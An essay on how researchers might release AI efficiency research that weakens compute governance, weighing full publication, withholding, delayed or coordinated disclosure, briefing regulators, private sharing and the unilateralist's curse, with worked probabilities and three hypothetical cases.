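A researcher whose employer has no policy on work that weakens regulation has to decide whether and how to release it. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) splits this decision into five questions: what ways of releasing research exist, when each is appropriate, what process people use to choose, who takes part, and who manages and pays for all this. The first question covers what to release, when, and to whom. Researchers already make these choices, often for practical or commercial reasons, when they post a paper without its training data or promote only some results to journalists.

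### Publishing in full, or without the code

Full publication lets anyone check the work, as the Stanford group did with Muon, or build on it. The author gets credit and gives up nothing. But if the result turns out to be more dangerous than the author thought, nobody can withdraw it. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) compares access to a ratchet, which turns only one way.

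Leaving out the code mainly slows people who couldn't have written it themselves. Leaving out the tuning details slows more skilled readers too, but often not by much. For example, DiLoCo's outer update has two settings, with published values of 0.7 and 0.9. If its inventors had kept these values secret, a reader could try ten values of each setting, training a model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for each of the 100 combinations. This would take 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 12 hours on 16 H100s. The search would take longer if the right settings for small models didn't work for large ones.

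AI agents are also getting better at filling in details that a paper omits. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found a software exploit from only a rough idea of what it concerned. An agent can usually test an exploit with little computing power, but some training methods show their value only in a run on thousands of chips. Omitting details therefore works best for methods that are expensive to test. It doesn't stop a well-staffed laboratory, though, and it loses the author some citations and makes the claims harder for reviewers to check.

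### Delay, and the comparison with software flaws

An author can delay publication until a set date, reconsider every few months, or wait for an event, such as another group announcing the same method. The main drawback is the risk of losing credit to that group. Delay is useful only if somebody uses the time.

Computer security researchers can take a middle course called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker, who can fix it before the details become public. For over a decade, Google's researchers let makers choose the timetable, and many fixes took more than six months or never came. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for such flaws, explains that it therefore set a 90-day deadline. Makers fixed 95.5% of the flaws in time, on figures up to July 2025. The team's longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown,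 two flaws in the design of computer processors.

Security teams are now shortening these deadlines because AI makes it more likely that attackers will find the same flaw during the wait. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that Project Zero will shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets deadlines, starting in January 2027, of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. It allows more time for flaws that require a change to a technical specification, since people can't always agree on the change that quickly.

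Rules about compute are slow to change. American officials took a year to stop sales of Nvidia's H800 chip to China and four years to close the gap that allowed remote access, and a treaty needs the consent of every party.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, states what a private head start has to achieve. Defenders must have their protection in place before adversaries get the capability some other way, and before the planned release. Commey's subject is the release of AI models, but the condition also fits a training method. Let μ be 1 divided by the average time to a repair, λ be 1 divided by the average time until somebody else finds the method, and τ the length of the delay. If both events are equally likely to happen at any time, the chance that the repair comes first is

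μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

The times in this table are illustrative guesses.

| Case | Time to repair | Time until others find it | Delay | Chance that the repair comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 30 days | 1 year | 90 days | 89% |
| Rule that needs a new law | 3 years | 1 year | 90 days | 7% |
| The same, with no end date | 3 years | 1 year | Unlimited | 25% |
| The same, in a field with few rivals | 3 years | 5 years | 3 years | 50% |
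| Draft verification scheme | 6 months | 1 year | 6 months | 52% |

A delay long enough to fix a software flaw does almost nothing when the fix is a change to a law. Even permanent secrecy helps only one time in four if others find the method within a year on average. Choosing a quicker repair can help more than waiting longer. For example, verification researchers might be able to rework a draft scheme in months if no government has signed it yet. An author who delays should therefore be able to say what the repair is, who is working on it and roughly when they will finish.

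### Telling regulators first

If an author tells officials and verification researchers about a result before publishing, they can start repairing the governance measures it weakens sooner. They need to know how much bandwidth, memory or compute the method saves, how large a model the author tested, and how much quality the model lost. The author loses a few weeks, and may need legal advice if the conversation includes unpublished technical details.

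An early warning can speed up even a slow repair. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that governments had set deadlines as late as 2035 for the move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move several years from now, but brought their plans forward after finding the weaknesses in older codes.

A warning to a government fails if the office that receives it has nobody who understands the result or no power to act on it. Officials might pass what they learn to developers in their own country, or ask the author to stay silent indefinitely. Researchers in different countries may not agree on which government to tell, especially if the result weakens an American export control.

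### Publishing with a measurement or a repair

The author can also put the warning in the paper. A paper on a new optimiser could report how the required bandwidth changes with model size, at what point a bandwidth limit would stop working, and what other constraints remain, such as the memory each worker needs. A co-author who works on verification could propose a replacement for the limit. This takes extra experiments that may not interest machine-learning conference reviewers.

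In November 2026, Anthropic published papers on a new attack on lattice cryptography. A group of independent experts published advice on precautions the same day, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group could do so because Anthropic had shared its results with several members two weeks earlier. The assessment explained that the attack was far too slow to threaten current standards. It advised users to choose the highest security level their applications could support and to combine codes that rely on different mathematics.

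CIRG also asked AI companies to report which codes had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. An optimiser's inventor could likewise report failed attempts to reduce communication and the effort spent on each. This would help treaty designers see where a limit still holds, though it would also save other engineers from repeating the failures.

A paper that proposes a repair can still do harm if no government adopts it. Authors who want to publish also have a motive to exaggerate how well the repair would work.

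### Sharing privately

An author who doesn't want to publish can still give the method to a few people who need it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, discusses this option for safety research that could also make models more capable. A commenter gave the example of scalable oversight, methods for supervising models too capable for people to check unaided. Another participant suggested that a trusted intermediary could judge which details are safe to share.

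The post's main candidate for this role was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities, although the public description doesn't mention sharing protective methods. A commenter asked how many staff the Forum had, whom they answered to and what its workshops had achieved. The post's author admitted recommending it without enough independent evidence.

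The Forum also seems a poor choice to receive efficiency methods, because its members have the chips to benefit most from them. A government institute that doesn't train frontier models would be better, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports early with third parties because it has seen this lead to leaks and slower fixes.

Private sharing also affects who has to wait. In Commey's baseline, which rests on assumed rates, well-resourced adversaries need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders need 1.43. After a year, 61% of those adversaries would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders, so withholding delays defenders more. It is most effective against casual misusers, who have few other ways to get the capability. Withholding an efficiency method could similarly delay university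 safety groups more than large laboratories if only the laboratories can develop their own version. An author could partly correct this by sharing the method privately with those groups.

Authors get little public credit for work they share privately, and outsiders can't tell whether they had good reasons for secrecy. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for safety research that would also suit efficiency work. A committee with at least two members from outside the project records:

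- who could misuse the material and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- how widely to share the material
- when to reconsider

Researchers who withhold material can keep a public log of the kind of material withheld, the review date and the names of the people who approved the restriction. They can also let anyone contest the decision, which would trigger a review by a committee with at least half its members replaced. These measures make it harder to pass off commercial secrecy as caution. But they are a lot of work for a small research group, and competitors can learn from the log that there is something worth looking for.

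### Dropping the project

A researcher can drop a risky project before it produces a result that could leak. The author loses least by doing this at the start, so Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks then, as medical researchers do for studies on people. A doctoral student loses little by dropping an idea after two weeks, but may not get a degree if they drop it after three years.

Dropping the project achieves little if another group is close to the same result. The cautious researcher then has no say in how that group releases the work, and regulators may get no warning. The researcher could at least warn verification researchers privately that the idea looks feasible.

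### The unilateralist's curse

Several researchers may have the same result, and it takes only one of them to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this makes harmful publication too likely even if everyone involved wants what is best for the world. Suppose that publishing a method would do more harm than good, that N people have it, and that each has a chance p of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

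1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten people each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish a method, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is for the people who have the result to discuss their evidence and reasons. They may not be able to do this if they don't know about each other, or if sharing the information is itself dangerous.

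Researchers can also give less weight to their own judgement that publishing is wise. The winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. Similarly, a researcher who wants to publish can ask whether publishing would still seem wise if everyone else with the result had decided against it. The more people who have the result, the stronger the case for publishing should be before any one of them publishes it.

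The third remedy is to leave the decision to the group, whatever each member privately believes. Members can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would turn out. In the example with ten people, the chance that six or more wrongly vote to publish is about one in 7,000. That figure holds only if their mistakes are independent, and people who read the same papers and want the same kind of career are likely to make the same mistakes.

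The choice of voters also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an action is harmful may stop developing the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those still able to do it would be biased in its favour. A vote on efficiency research could be biased in this way if the engineers who worry most about it have moved to other work.

The same formula applies in reverse when any one person can block a useful release. Suppose ten people must approve publishing a compression method that would help safety researchers and do little harm. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. This can happen in companies that require many approvals or on papers with many authors.

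Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice, because people who defied their contemporaries often brought about important progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the same point its main objection. One of the original paper's examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most others with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars used to be too deferential, whereas modern science rewards independence.

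That reply is plausible for efficiency research, where authors get credit for publishing first and few rules restrict them. But Ellsberg's example is relevant to a researcher whom officials have asked to keep quiet about a means of governing AI that no longer works. The researcher could tell the public that it no longer works without publishing the method that made it ineffective.

### Three hypothetical results

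The same questions lead to different answers for different kinds of efficiency work.

| | Optimiser that needs a tenth of the communication | Routine 4-bit compression | Kernel that makes monitoring cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which lever does it weaken?** | Bandwidth limits and the detection of large sites | Oversight of use, very slightly | Export controls, slightly |
| **How soon would others publish it?** | Perhaps in years | Probably in months | Probably in months |
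| **Who can use it?** | Developers with chips at several sites | Anyone who runs open models | Mostly companies that check their models' outputs |
| **What protection does it bring?** | Little beyond a warning | Slightly better models for safety research | More checking for the same money |
| **Could a repair come first?** | Possibly, for a scheme still in draft | This result hardly needs one | This result hardly needs one |

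**The optimiser.** In the earlier example, training with DiLoCo needed at least 8 Mbit/s and a service with 1,000 users needed 1.6 Mbit/s, so a regulator had a little room to set a limit that blocked the training but allowed the service. A further tenfold cut would bring training down to 0.8 Mbit/s, and any limit that allowed the service would then also allow the training, though inspectors could still count chips.

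A cautious author could brief verification researchers first, publish the bandwidth figures as a warning, and withhold the method until a set review date while those researchers look for alternatives. If another group published an equivalent method before then, the author would have little reason to keep waiting. An author who had tested the optimiser only on small models could also postpone the large test, since its success would be valuable information for others.

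A routine improvement to a compression method might make a 4-bit model slightly more accurate without letting it run on smaller hardware. Withholding it would do almost nothing to preserve the means of governing AI, and publishing the code would let safety researchers use it immediately.

A method that worked as well at 2 bits as at 4 would need more thought before publication. It would shrink a model with 70 billion parameters from 35 GB to about 17.5 GB, so the model could fit on one 24 GB gaming card instead of two. Many routine papers could together produce such a method without any one of them looking dangerous, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "slow drip problem".

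Suppose the new kernel lets a model read text three times as fast but doesn't speed up writing. A safety classifier only reads, so its check in the earlier example would add about 4% to the cost of inference instead of 11%. The kernel would also speed up reinforcement learning a little. If reading takes 5% of training time, each round would take 0.95 + 0.05/3 ≈ 0.97 times as long as before. The author could publish the code with both measurements, because companies are more likely to adopt a check they can install easily. If the kernel also made writing faster, training would speed up much more, and the author would have to weigh that against the cheaper monitoring.

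### Where people would still disagree

Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that many disagreements about openness come from different beliefs about the risks, about whether restrictions work, and about how soon much more capable systems will arrive. All three beliefs affect the decision about the optimiser. Someone who thinks governments will never agree on a bandwidth limit, or would abuse one, has no reason to protect it. Someone who wants such a limit may still publish if they expect others to find the method within months. People who expect dangerous models within two years can't wait for a law that takes three, so they may care more about keeping the method secret or finding a quicker repair. If such models are twenty years away, others will probably have published the method long before they arrive.

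Researchers who agree on every measurement in the compression paper could still disagree about publishing it, mostly over whether to judge that paper alone or the whole line of research. Someone who looks only at the paper sees almost no harm in publishing it, while someone who follows Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge the line of research may see another step towards running capable models on ordinary computers.

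The effect of publishing the kernel depends mainly on what companies would do with the savings. Publication improves safety if they check more outputs, but it mostly helps them build stronger models if they keep the same checks and spend the money on training. An author could ask the companies most likely to use the kernel how much they check now and whether cost stops them from checking more.
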